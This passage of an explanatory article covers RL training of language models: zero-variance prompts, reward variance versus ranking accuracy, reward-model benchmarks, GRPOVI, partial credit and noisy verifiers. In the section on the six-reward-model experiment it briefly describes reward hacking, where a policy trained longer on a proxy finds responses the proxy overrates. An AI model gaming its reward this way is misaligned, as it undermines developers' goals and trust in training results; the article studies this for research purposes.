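In most reports, the share of prompts that give no signal is larger later in training. In the MATH run that Yu and colleagues analysed, it rose from 53.6% in the early stage to 61.0% in the middle and 61.8% late in training. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports a steady increase in prompts that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answered correctly every time. As these accumulate, fewer prompts in each batch contribute to the gradient, which becomes smaller and noisier. If 60% of prompts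 had zero reward variance, only about 205 prompts in a batch of 512, the size DAPO uses, would contribute. DAPO keeps sampling until the batch is full of prompts with both correct and incorrect answers.

Bay and Yearick tried to reproduce DAPO's curve by shifting the Big-Math pass rates upwards. The result fitted well ($R^2 = 0.92$), but a generic curve that rises and levels off fitted better (0.98), so the match is weak support for their model. They also simulated 6,000 prompts, each with its own one-logit policy. The zero-variance share followed the formula almost perfectly as it rose towards 100%. This was expected, because the simulation draws independent 0/1 rewards, as the formula assumes.

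Easy prompts stop giving signal first. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models with Intrinsic Exploration* (2025) compares prompts by perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model. Qwen models reached all-correct answers sooner on low-perplexity prompts, and these prompts had a higher share of zero-variance groups late in training.

A small set of prompts can give no training signal. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the model learned nothing from GRPO training on 30 safety prompts, each of which came up about 80 times, but did learn from a set of 1,000. A likely reason is that the model often refused a harmful request in all eight responses, so all eight earned the same reward of 1. The researchers did not measure the share of zero-variance groups, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

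The share can also rise without the policy improving, because its responses become more alike. *DAPO* describes a rapid fall in entropy (the randomness of the policy's token choices) under plain GRPO, after which the responses in some groups were nearly identical. Suppose a policy solves a problem 30% of the time, so 5.8% of its groups of eight have zero variance. If it then converges on a wrong answer and solves the problem only 3% of the time, the figure rises to 78%. If it instead converges on the right answer and solves the problem 97% of the time, the figure is also 78%. A growing share can therefore reflect either success or premature convergence, and distinguishing them requires counting all-correct and all-incorrect groups separately.

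The average reward also doesn't show what share of prompts give no signal. Mahrooghi and colleagues point out that an average near 0.5 can come from a mixture of very easy and very hard questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide based on practical training experience, therefore advises logging the fraction of prompts with zero reward variance from the first step.

### Training only on zero-variance problems

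*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* introduces a dataset called Zero-Variance MATH to study what prompts that give no signal do when nothing else is in the batch. It contains 190 MATH problems on which the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model had either succeeded in all 512 attempts or failed in all 512. This is a much stricter test than a group of eight attempts, because 512 failures rule out pass rates above about 0.6%, and 512 successes rule out pass rates below about 99.4%.

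During GRPO training on these problems, the advantages vanished and the KL penalty dominated the updates. The researchers conclude that training on such problems mainly limits how far the policy drifts and does not improve its abilities.

The KL penalty is a poor substitute for a reward signal because it contains no information about which answers are correct. Training normally starts from the reference copy, where the penalty is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so it can only pull the policy back after something else has moved it. In a mixed batch, the informative prompts move the policy, and the penalty on the zero-variance prompts opposes that movement. Without a KL penalty, as in DAPO, a zero-variance group has no effect on the policy.

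## Why can a less accurate reward model train a better policy?

Unlike a verifier that returns 0 or 1, a reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, but its scores can be so close together that training makes little progress. The usual accuracy test doesn't detect this problem because it measures only how often the reward model scores the better of two responses higher, not by how much.

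That test is *ranking accuracy*. Let $r_G$ be the ground truth reward, which expresses what the developers really want, and $r_P$ the proxy reward, which they use in training. The accuracy of $r_P$ is the share of response pairs that it puts in the same order as $r_G$:

$$\text{acc}(r_P) = \Pr\left[\, \text{sign}\left(r_P(x,y) - r_P(x,y')\right) = \text{sign}\left(r_G(x,y) - r_G(x,y')\right) \right].$$

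Benchmarks estimate it from pairs that humans or stronger models have ranked. Consider three responses to one prompt, which the policy initially gives with equal probability:

| Response | Ground truth | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 0.52 | 0.8 |
| Good | 0.8 | 0.51 | 1 |
| Poor | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| *Accuracy* | | 3 of 3 pairs | 2 of 3 pairs |
| *Reward variance* | 0.187 | 0.00007 | 0.187 |

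If the policy has one logit per response and follows gradient flow, training with reward model B raises the expected ground truth reward from 0.6 to 0.75 in about 4.5 units of time, compared with about 155 for reward model A. But training with B moves the policy towards the second-best response, so the ground truth reward levels off at about 0.8. With A, it eventually approaches 1, passing the reward reached with B after more than 200 units.

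When training follows the gradient of the expected proxy reward $V_P$, the expected ground truth reward $V_G$ changes at the speed

$$\frac{dV_G}{dt} = \nabla V_P \cdot \nabla V_G.$$

This inner product equals the product of the two gradients' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Low reward variance makes $\nabla V_P$ short, and ranking errors can turn it away from $\nabla V_G$. A less accurate reward model can therefore train a better policy if its gradient is much longer and still points in roughly the same direction as $\nabla V_G$.

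### Accuracy does not determine speed

Razin and colleagues proved in 2025 that the difference in speed can be arbitrarily large. Their Theorem 2 measures speed by the time $t_\Delta$ it takes for the expected ground truth reward on a training prompt to rise by $\Delta$. For any initial policy, they construct a perfectly accurate reward model that raises this reward slowly and an almost completely inaccurate one that raises it quickly.

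The slow reward model ranks all responses correctly but squeezes their rewards into a band of width $1/T$. The reward standard deviation is then at most $1/T$, and a version of the earlier time bound gives

$$t_\Delta \ge 2N\left(1 - e^{-\Delta/2}\right) T,$$

where $N$ is the number of training prompts. Since $T$ can be any number above 1, there is no limit to how slow training can be.

The fast reward model picks out a single response $y^+$ whose ground truth reward exceeds the initial average by more than $\Delta$. It gives $y^+$ a reward of 1 and every other response a reward close to zero, in the wrong order. Only pairs that include $y^+$ can come out right, so if all pairs count equally, the accuracy is at most 2 divided by the number of possible responses. Yet every response except $y^+$ scores below average from the start, and the policy moves towards $y^+$. If any KL penalty is weak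 enough,

$$t_\Delta \le \frac{4N}{(1-\rho)^4}\left(\frac{1}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \frac{1}{\rho}\right).$$

Here $\pi_0(y^+)$ is the initial probability of $y^+$, and $\rho$ is the probability of $y^+$ that guarantees the desired rise even if all other responses have a reward of −1. This limit doesn't depend on $T$, but it is high if $y^+$ is initially rare.

The full theorem covers almost any pair of accuracies. At nearly every level of accuracy, there are therefore reward models that train a policy quickly and others that train it slowly, so high accuracy does not itself cause slow training.

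Multiplying the slow reward model's rewards by $T$ would fix it, but scaling doesn't fix every slow reward model. Razin and colleagues point out that a reward model can give nearly equal rewards to all the likely responses and a much higher one to an excellent response that the policy almost never produces. Its rewards then already span the whole permitted range, so they can't be scaled up.

### The better reward model can depend on the policy

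Suppose a problem has two good solutions, one algebraic and one geometric. One reward model gives 1 to the algebraic solution and −1 to everything else, while another does the same for the geometric solution. A policy that often uses algebra and almost never geometry learns quickly from the first reward model but slowly from the second, because the second gives −1 to nearly all its responses. The second reward model is better for a policy with the opposite tendencies.

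Theorem 3 of Razin and colleagues makes this precise. It compares policies that give one good response a probability of at least $c$ and another at most $1/T^2$. Training on a reward model that recognises the likely response takes a time that depends on $c$ but not on $T$. Training on one that recognises only the unlikely response takes at least

$$\frac{N}{\sqrt{2}}\left(1 - e^{-\Delta/2}\right) T.$$

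All the policies in the theorem start with the same expected ground truth reward, so the difference doesn't come from some policies starting out better. No single ranking of reward models can therefore be right for every policy.

Both theorems assume gradient flow and a *tabular* policy, which has a separate logit for every response to every prompt. Only the guarantees of fast training require the policy to be tabular. The results showing slow training use a general time bound that also covers neural networks, though with a weaker exponent and a factor for how strongly the parameters affect the logits. Nobody has a comparable guarantee of fast training for a large language model, where raising the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of many others.

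Accuracy is enough when a reward model is used for *best-of-N sampling* instead of training. The policy generates $N$ responses, and the system returns the one with the highest reward. Only the order of the rewards matters, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this use.

### An experiment with six reward models

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues first finetuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions with good answers. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. As the ground truth, they used a strong existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human preferences.

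They trained five reward models on pairs of responses that ArmoRM had ranked. The models differed in their share of *on-policy* pairs, whose responses the initial policy had written. The remaining *off-policy* pairs came from UltraFeedback, where other models had written the responses. They made a sixth reward model by multiplying ArmoRM's rewards by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which keeps every ranking intact.

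| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Perfectly accurate, low variance | 0.111 | 1 | 1 |
| Ground truth (ArmoRM) | 0.256 | 1 | 1 |

These variances are comparable because the researchers divided each model's rewards by their standard deviation over 5,000 responses, ten for each of 500 prompts. This makes the total variance 1, so each figure is roughly the share of variance within prompts. For ArmoRM, that share is only about a quarter. The rest is variance between prompts, which does not help train the policy to favor one response to a prompt over another.

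The researchers then trained the policy with RLOO for six epochs, using two responses per prompt and three runs per reward model. The perfectly accurate, low-variance model raised the ground truth reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. Even training on ArmoRM itself was slower at first than training on one of the proxies.

The proxies' advantage did not last. With longer training on a proxy, the ground truth reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. This is *reward hacking*, in which the policy finds responses that the proxy overrates. Policies trained with accurate reward models also reached a given ground truth reward while staying closer to their starting point, as measured by KL divergence.

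### How strong is the evidence for variance?

Across the six reward models, reward variance had a correlation of 0.834 with the gain in ground truth reward after one epoch. Accuracy alone had a negative correlation with the gain, at −0.283 for on-policy accuracy and −0.507 for off-policy accuracy. The average of reward variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.940. The negative correlations are partly due to the sixth reward model, which the researchers designed to have perfect accuracy but low variance.

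Six data points leave a lot of uncertainty. A correlation of 0.834 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.98. In the other set-ups that Razin and colleagues tried, all with the smaller Pythia-1B, reward variance alone was a much weaker predictor:

| Set-up | Variance alone | Variance and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.834 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.409 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-1B, finetuned on UltraFeedback | 0.259 | 0.286 |
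| Pythia-1B, different ground truth | 0.391 | 0.732 |
| Pythia-1B, different normalisation | 0.279 | 0.808 |

Razin and colleagues attribute the low figures for the policy finetuned on UltraFeedback to the similarity of the reward models, since the five trained ones had variances between 0.685 and 0.755. In the last set-up, they rescaled the reward models so that all had the same average reward variance at the start of training. The table still uses the original variances, which in this set-up show only how much of a model's total variation lies within prompts.

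The correlation between reward variance and the gain in proxy reward was far higher, at 0.982 for Pythia-2.8B. This is partly because reward models use different scales. If training with each of two reward models shifts the policy equally far towards the responses that model scores highly, the proxy gain is larger for the one with more widely spaced rewards. The gain in ground truth reward avoids this problem because its scale is the same for every reward model.

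Among the five trained reward models, variance rises from 0.314 to 0.630 as on-policy accuracy rises from 0.587 to 0.660, so these models alone can't show which of the two made training faster. The sixth model separates them, but artificially. Its rewards are a thousand times smaller on half of the prompts, so those prompts contribute almost nothing to the RLOO gradient. GRPO would largely cancel that factor because it divides by the group's standard deviation. ArmoRM provides more convincing evidence. It is perfectly accurate by definition and nobody had altered its relative scores, yet a proxy with higher variance beat it early in training.

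### Four public reward models

Razin and colleagues also compared four publicly available reward models on six policies. The first row of the table gives each reward model's score on RewardBench, a widely used accuracy benchmark. The other rows give the gain in ground truth reward after two epochs of RLOO.

| Policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
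| *RewardBench score* | 90.9 | 88.4 | 74.5 | 65.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | **0.176** | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | **0.320** | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | **0.124** | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Pythia-2.8B | **0.167** | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | **0.272** | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | **0.099** | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The three smaller policies each had a different best reward model, as Theorem 3 allows, although the top two for Pythia-1B were too close to tell apart. For the larger policies, the reward model with the highest benchmark score was always best, though only by a negligible margin in the last row. When the researchers repeated the 1B experiments with GRPO, the same reward models were best for Pythia-1B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, but for Llama-3.2-1B the differences between all four were within the noise.

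High reward variance is not enough on its own, as the results for RM-Gemma-2B show. It had the highest reward variance for all six policies and produced the largest gain in proxy reward each time, but it ranked only 64% to 68% of the policies' own response pairs correctly, the lowest accuracy of the reward models tested. Training Llama-3.2-1B with it raised the proxy reward by 0.898, nearly twice as much as training with either GRM model, but raised the ground truth reward by 0.274, slightly less than either GRM model did.

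### What accuracy benchmarks predict

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, supports the distinction between choosing responses and training on them. It introduced a harder accuracy benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of which require a reward model to pick the one correct response out of four. The researchers scored 113 reward models on the benchmark and used each for best-of-16 sampling on seven tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with performance on these tasks.

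The results were different with PPO. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that had only been through supervised finetuning. Very poor reward models produced poor policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones, provided that the reward model suited the policy. The researchers reported the best checkpoint of each run, so a reward model that merely trained the policy more slowly might not have stood out.

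A mismatch between reward model and policy hurt performance much more. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different lineage, such as one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. That model and Tulu 3 share the same base model, so different finetuning was enough to cause the drop. Performance also dropped when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Some of the reward models with the highest scores barely improved the policy.

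The mismatched reward models may have separated the policy's responses too little or ranked them wrongly, and the experiment does not show which. In either case, a score computed on other models' responses did not reveal the problem. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to a model from their own policy's lineage, instead of downloading the top model itself.

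### Counting only harmful errors

Ranking accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that the effect of a mistake depends on the policy. If a response scores below the policy's average reward, its advantage is negative and training generally makes it less likely, so misranking two such responses usually does little harm. Errors about responses that the policy almost never gives also matter little, because each response's contribution to the gradient is proportional to its probability. Some errors even help, by keeping the policy from getting stuck on mediocre responses.

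Shang and colleagues use this to define *harm-aware accuracy*. Each test example has a preferred response $y^+$ and one or more rejected responses $y^-_k$. The reward model passes if

$$\max_k r_P(x, y^-_k) < \max\left\{ r_P(x, y^+),\; \bar V_P(x) \right\},$$

where $\bar V_P(x)$ is the average proxy reward of responses sampled from the policy. Suppose this average is 0.6, the preferred response scores 0.3 and the best rejected response scores 0.5. Ordinary accuracy counts an error, but harm-aware accuracy does not, since training would make both responses less likely. If the rejected response scored 0.7, both measures would count an error.

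The researchers tested the measure on four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They trained each one with RLOO on UltraFeedback prompts, using 13 different reward models and three runs per combination, again with ArmoRM as the ground truth. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in ground truth reward better than ordinary accuracy did. Choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also usually led to a gain closer to the best achievable than choosing by ordinary accuracy did. Giving more weight to responses the policy was likely to produce did not consistently help.

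Even so, the rank correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. Predictions were much worse with accuracy measured on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts.

Under this definition, a reward model that scores every response in the test set below the policy's average passes every example, even if it ranks all of them wrongly. Like ordinary accuracy, it does not measure how far apart the rewards are, so it complements reward variance rather than replacing it.

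### Can developers raise the variance?

The simplest way to raise reward variance is to multiply all rewards by a constant, but this amplifies the noise in the gradient estimate as much as the signal. It also weakens any KL penalty relative to the reward, and Adam largely cancels the change in gradient size. In preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues, rescaling did not change the pattern of results. They leave open whether more complex scaling could help, especially with more responses per prompt.

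They also suggest training reward models to separate good and bad responses by a larger margin, but they did not test this. Reward models usually learn by minimising

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(r_P(x,y^+) - r_P(x,y^-))}\right)$$

for a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$. Replacing the reward difference in the exponent with the difference minus a margin $\mu$ pushes the two rewards further apart. If this widened all gaps by the same factor, it would amount to rescaling. To be useful, it would have to separate responses that the current reward model scores almost equally, and those have to be responses that the policy actually produces.

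The experiment with Pythia-2.8B suggests a more direct method, which is to include on-policy pairs in the reward model's training data. As their share rose from 0% to 100%, reward variance doubled and on-policy accuracy improved from 0.587 to 0.660. Off-policy accuracy fell from 0.762 to 0.630, but most of that drop came between 75% and 100%. The method costs more, since someone has to label new responses for each policy. It also depends on the policy being unlike the existing data, because with the policy finetuned on UltraFeedback, the reward model without on-policy pairs already had a variance of 0.746.

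Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, change the rewards during policy training instead. Their method, GRPOVI, takes the rewards $r_1 \ge \dots \ge r_G$ of a group and replaces them with the values $z_1, \dots, z_G$ that solve

$$\max_z \sum_i p_i z_i^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i p_i z_i = \sum_i p_i r_i, \quad z_1 \ge \dots \ge z_G, \quad a \le z_i \le b.$$

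Here $p_i$ is the probability of response $i$ under the initial policy, rescaled so that the group's probabilities sum to 1, and $a$ and $b$ are the lowest and highest possible rewards. With the mean fixed, maximising the sum of squares maximises the variance. Yang and colleagues prove that some solution has at most three distinct values. In that solution, the top responses receive $b$, the bottom ones receive $a$, and any in between share a single value. Their algorithm sorts the rewards and then finds this solution in one pass, so it adds negligible computation.

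If four equally probable responses have rewards of 0.52, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, and the limits are 0 and 1, GRPOVI changes the rewards to 1, 1, 0.02 and 0. This raises the variance from 0.000125 to 0.245. It also widens the gap between the second and third responses from 0.01 to 0.98, even though a difference of 0.01 may just be error in the reward model. If all four rewards were exactly 0.50, GRPOVI could still give two responses 1 and the other two 0, because the constraints allow it to break ties arbitrarily. GRPOVI doesn't change rewards that are already 0 or 1, so it has no effect with an ordinary verifier.

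Yang and colleagues trained a Pythia model with two of the public reward models from the earlier experiments, GRM-Gemma-2-2B and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B. They used groups of eight responses and repeated each run four times. After the same number of steps, GRPOVI achieved a higher ground truth reward than plain GRPO with both reward models, on both training and test prompts.

Higher reward variance is an unlikely explanation for this result, because GRPO divides the adjusted rewards by their standard deviation. In the four-response example, the advantages change from 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 to 1.00, 1.00, −0.98 and −1.02. Their mean square is 1 in both cases, but the adjustment nearly removes the differences within the top and bottom halves and widens the gap between the halves. The time bound does not predict a benefit from this change either, since it only limits how fast training can be. A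 comparison with a cruder rule, such as giving 1 to the better half of each group and 0 to the rest, would show whether the optimisation contributes anything.

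## Can rewards that vary still stall or mislead training?

Training can start with high reward variance and still fail to produce a policy that gives good responses. The variance can disappear early because the policy settles on a decent response that isn't the best. It can also come from luck or from errors in the reward, in which case it either carries no information about quality or pushes training in the wrong direction.

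### How a middling response crowds out the best one

Take a single prompt and a policy with one logit per response. Under gradient flow, the logit $z_y$ of response $y$ changes at the speed

$$\frac{dz_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,A(y), \qquad A(y) = r(y) - V.$$

A response's logit changes in proportion to the product of its probability and its advantage, $\pi(y)A(y)$. A rare, excellent response has a large advantage but a tiny probability, so its logit rises slowly. The logit of a common response that is only somewhat better than average can rise much faster. Because probabilities sum to 1, this can lower the rare response's probability even while its logit is rising.

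Shang and colleagues simulated this with five responses. The best earns a reward of 1, a middling one earns 0.8 and three poor ones earn −1 each. In one run, the policy initially gives the best response a probability of 5%, the middling one 50% and each poor one 15%. The expected reward is then 0, so each response's advantage equals its reward. The middling response's logit rises at a speed of $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, and the best response's at only $0.05 \times 1 = 0.05$.

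Gradient flow from this starting point gives approximately:

| Time | Best | Middling | Poor (all three) | Expected reward | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 50% | 45% | 0 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 2.4% | 86% | 11% | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 27 | 0.7% | 97% | 2% | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| 11,000 | 0.02% | 99.97% | <0.01% | 0.80 | 0.0002 |
| Over 30,000 | 50% | 50% | <0.1% | 0.90 | 0.01 |

The expected reward climbs quickly to almost 0.8 as the policy shifts probability away from the poor responses. By then the best response is only 0.2 better than average and so rare that its logit hardly moves. Its probability keeps falling until the poor responses have nearly vanished, then recovers very slowly.

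If the training reward for the middling response is −1 instead of 0.8, the best response is the only one above average, and it reaches a probability of 50% in less than 10 units of time. Yet the initial reward variance is only 0.19, compared with 0.82 for the true reward. Choosing between the two reward functions by initial variance would therefore favor the one that is thousands of times slower. Shang and colleagues point out that the time bound for low initial variance does not explain the delay under the true reward, which occurs because the variance collapses during training.

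### The theorem and its two time scales

Their Theorem 1 turns the example into a general result for policies with one logit per response. One response $y_\star$ is the best, one is middling but better than the initial average, and all others are worse than average. Let $t_\star$ be the time until the expected ground truth reward comes within a fixed distance of the best possible when training uses the ground truth reward. Let $t_\star^{\text{low}}$ be the same time when training instead gives the middling response the lowest reward. If the initial probability $\pi_0(y_\star)$ is small enough, then

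$$t_\star \ge c_1\, \pi_0(y_\star)^{-14/13}, \qquad t_\star^{\text{low}} \le c_2\, \pi_0(y_\star)^{-1},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ stay bounded away from zero and infinity as the best response becomes rarer.

The proof of the lower bound has two steps. First, the probability of $y_\star$ keeps falling until the middling response has all but about $\pi_0(y_\star)^{14/13}$ of the probability. Second, the gradient of such a concentrated policy is so small that the time needed to leave this region is inversely proportional to the remaining probability. The upper bound is simpler to prove because $y_\star$ gains probability from the start when the middling response has a low reward.

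The difference between the two times grows without limit as $y_\star$ becomes rarer, but the guaranteed ratio between them doubles only when $y_\star$ becomes $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ times rarer. The simulated delay is far larger than the theorem guarantees. The poor responses in the simulation start with a total probability of 45%, whereas the theorem would require 4% to 8%, so the effect also occurs in cases that the proof doesn't cover.

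Lowering the middling reward therefore speeds up training when the middling response is above average and much more likely than the best one. But it does harm if the policy hardly ever samples the best response. Training on the true reward would at least reach a reward of 0.8 quickly, whereas the altered reward leaves the policy in a flat region with almost nothing to learn from.

The same mechanism makes some reward-model errors harmful even without reward hacking. If a reward model gives a common but poor response a middling score, the policy can get stuck producing that response even though the best response still has the highest score.

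### Similar responses can rise together

Shang and colleagues also study policies in which each response has a feature vector $\phi(y)$ and its logit is the inner product $\phi(y) \cdot \theta$ with shared parameters $\theta$. The logit's speed becomes

$$\frac{dz_y}{dt} = \pi(y)A(y)\,\|\phi(y)\|^2 + \sum_{y' \ne y} \pi(y')A(y')\;\phi(y') \cdot \phi(y).$$

Each response now pulls similar responses along with it and pushes opposed ones the other way. In a second simulation the starting probabilities are the same as before, the best response's feature vector has length 1.5 and the middling one's has length 1. Only the inner product between the two varies:

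| Inner product | Initial speed of the best response's logit | Initial speed of the middling response's logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| −1.06 | −0.31 | 0.35 |
| 1.06 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

When the middling and best responses have opposed features, raising the probability of the middling response lowers that of the best one, and the policy stalls for longer than it does when the features are unrelated. Shang and colleagues prove that in some such cases the expected reward never exceeds the reward of the middling response, even though some parameters would make the best response almost certain.

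When the middling response and the best response $y_\star$ have similar features, raising the probability of the middling one helps raise the probability of the best one. Under certain conditions on the feature vectors, training on the true reward then takes time of at most order $1/\pi_0(y_\star)$. If the two responses are similar enough, giving the middling one a low reward keeps the policy from ever getting close to the best reward, because lowering the middling response's probability also keeps the best one's probability low.

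These results assume exact gradients and a single prompt. When Shang and colleagues repeated the first simulation with sampled responses, the policy got stuck in the same way.

### Should partly correct answers earn partial credit?

Partial credit is a common way to create reward variance when full success is rare, but it also creates responses that earn intermediate rewards. To test whether language models get stuck producing such responses, Shang and colleagues appended the same two instructions, such as starting the response with a verb, to each of 4,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The instructions came from IFBench, a benchmark of constraints that a program can check. The researchers trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model using GRPO, with 96 responses per prompt, under two reward schemes. One gave 0.5 for each constraint that a response satisfied, and the other gave 1 for satisfying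 both and 0 otherwise.

When the model initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one. The all-or-nothing reward taught it both in only about half of the runs. In the other half it learned neither, because success depended on sampling enough fully correct responses early on. When the model initially satisfied both constraints about equally often, both rewards tended to work. Experiments with a Llama and an OLMo model gave similar results.

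Shang and colleagues also report counterexamples, in which the initial probabilities of two constraints were just as uneven but the model learned both quickly under partial credit. The all-or-nothing reward sometimes failed on these pairs, often because the model almost never satisfied both constraints at the start. Since the researchers chose pairs that showed representative behaviour, the experiment establishes that partial credit can cause a stall but not how often.

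A small model suggests why uneven probabilities are not enough. Suppose that the policy satisfies the easy constraint with probability $q_1$ and the hard one with probability $q_2$, independently, and that a separate parameter controls the log-odds of each. The gradient for the hard constraint's parameter is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, q_2(1-q_2) \;\text{ (partial credit)}, \qquad q_1\, q_2(1-q_2) \;\text{ (all or nothing)}.$$

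Partial credit cannot cause a stall here. Training with it is always at least half as fast as training with the all-or-nothing reward, and it is faster whenever $q_1$ is below one half. A response that satisfies both constraints shares a feature with a response that satisfies only the easy one, so their probabilities rise together. A stall requires a conflict between the constraints, such as when habits that help with the easy one make the model less likely to satisfy the hard one.

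### Noise raises the variance without adding signal

Rewards can also vary for reasons unrelated to the response. A language model that grades answers may give the same answer 0.6 once and 0.8 the next time. Write the reward as $r = \bar r(y) + \varepsilon$, where $\bar r(y)$ is the average reward of response $y$ and $\varepsilon$ is noise that averages to zero for every response. Its covariance with the log-probability gradient is then zero, so

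$$\nabla V = \text{Cov}(r, g) = \text{Cov}(\bar r, g), \qquad \text{Var}(r) = \text{Var}(\bar r) + \text{Var}(\varepsilon).$$

The noise increases the variance of both the rewards and the gradient estimate, but doesn't change the expected gradient. At a pass rate of 1%, for example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 raises the variance of 0/1 rewards from 0.0099 to about 0.1, so training needs about ten times as many responses to estimate the gradient as reliably.

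Noise in the reward can also hide a lack of learning signal in the training log. Eight wrong answers to a problem would normally form a zero-variance group, but with a little noise they get eight different rewards. The share of zero-variance groups can therefore drop to zero even though the policy has nothing more to learn from.

### Separating luck from real differences

In *p1* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the two parts of the variance can be measured separately. The policy writes system prompts, which are general instructions placed before a user's question, and a second model with fixed parameters answers the questions. The reward for a system prompt is the share of correct answers.

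Suppose that the policy writes $N$ system prompts for one question and the fixed model gives $M$ answers with each. If system prompt $n$ leads to a correct answer with probability $p_n$, the expected variance of the measured rewards is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)\frac{v}{M} \;+\; \text{Var}(p_n).$$

The first term is the variance due to luck in the answers, where $v$ is the average of $p_n(1-p_n)$ over the $N$ system prompts. The second term is the variance of the system prompts' true success rates, and the policy can learn which system prompts are better only from this term. If half of 16 system prompts have a success rate of 45% and the other half 55%, the second term is 0.0025. With one answer per system prompt, the first term is 0.232, and it takes about 93 answers per system prompt to bring it down to 0.0025.

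The variance $p(1-p)$ is noise here because the answers come from a model that training does not update. In ordinary training, the policy writes the answers, so this variance reflects choices that training can change.

Gao and colleagues found large real differences on IFBench, where a system prompt strongly affects whether the model follows instructions. On competition problems from AIME 2024, the differences were mostly due to chance. With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, training raised accuracy on IFBench from 35.0% to 39.5%, but training on all 30 AIME problems barely changed accuracy on AIME 2025, which went from 47.0% to 47.2%.

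They then trained on ten AIME problems one at a time, with three runs each. The gain in training reward rose roughly linearly with the real differences between system prompts. This is a more direct test than comparing benchmarks, which differ in many other ways.

Training on more questions does not necessarily help. Averaging over more questions reduces the effect of luck, but it can also hide real differences between system prompts, because a prompt that helps with one problem may hurt with another. Training on only two AIME problems, selected for large real differences, raised accuracy on AIME 2025 to 54.0%. The result depends heavily on which problems are selected, since another highly ranked pair reached 50.1% and a single problem lowered accuracy to 45.0%. On IFBench, where a good system prompt helps with most questions, training on selected subsets worked less well than training on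 all 64.

### What happens when a verifier makes random mistakes?

A verifier that errs at random adds noise and also weakens the signal. Suppose it accepts a wrong response with probability $f^+$ and rejects a correct one with probability $f^-$. The average reward for a correct response then exceeds that for an incorrect one by

$$J = 1 - f^+ - f^-,$$

and the expected gradient is $J$ times the gradient under a perfect verifier. At a pass rate of 10%, with both error rates equal, this gives:

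| Error rate | $J$ | Reward variance | Responses needed, relative to a perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.148 | 2.6 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.224 | 16 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 | no number is enough |

The reward variance rises to its maximum just as the signal disappears. (The last column assumes that gradient size does not depend on correctness and that the signal is small compared with the noise.)

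Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this means for GRPO. In the simplest case, with one correct and one incorrect response, the pass rate $p$ changes at a speed proportional to

$$\frac{J}{\tilde\sigma}\; p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\tilde\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noisy reward. If $J$ is positive, the pass rate eventually reaches 100%. If $J$ is zero it does not move on average, and if $J$ is negative it falls to zero. Random errors therefore change how fast training goes but not where it ends.

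Rad and colleagues add that halving $J$ roughly doubles the number of steps. When the error rates are equal, this is correct for a pass rate of 50%. For a pass rate of 1%, training is almost nine times slower according to the formula, because noise greatly inflates $\tilde\sigma$, which GRPO divides by.

They tested the theory by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Python problems with artificial verifier errors. Validation accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative. But if the number of steps is fixed, a model that learns more slowly also ends with lower accuracy. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that the model reached only 14.6% to 16.0% at $J = 0.3$, compared with 20.8% without errors.

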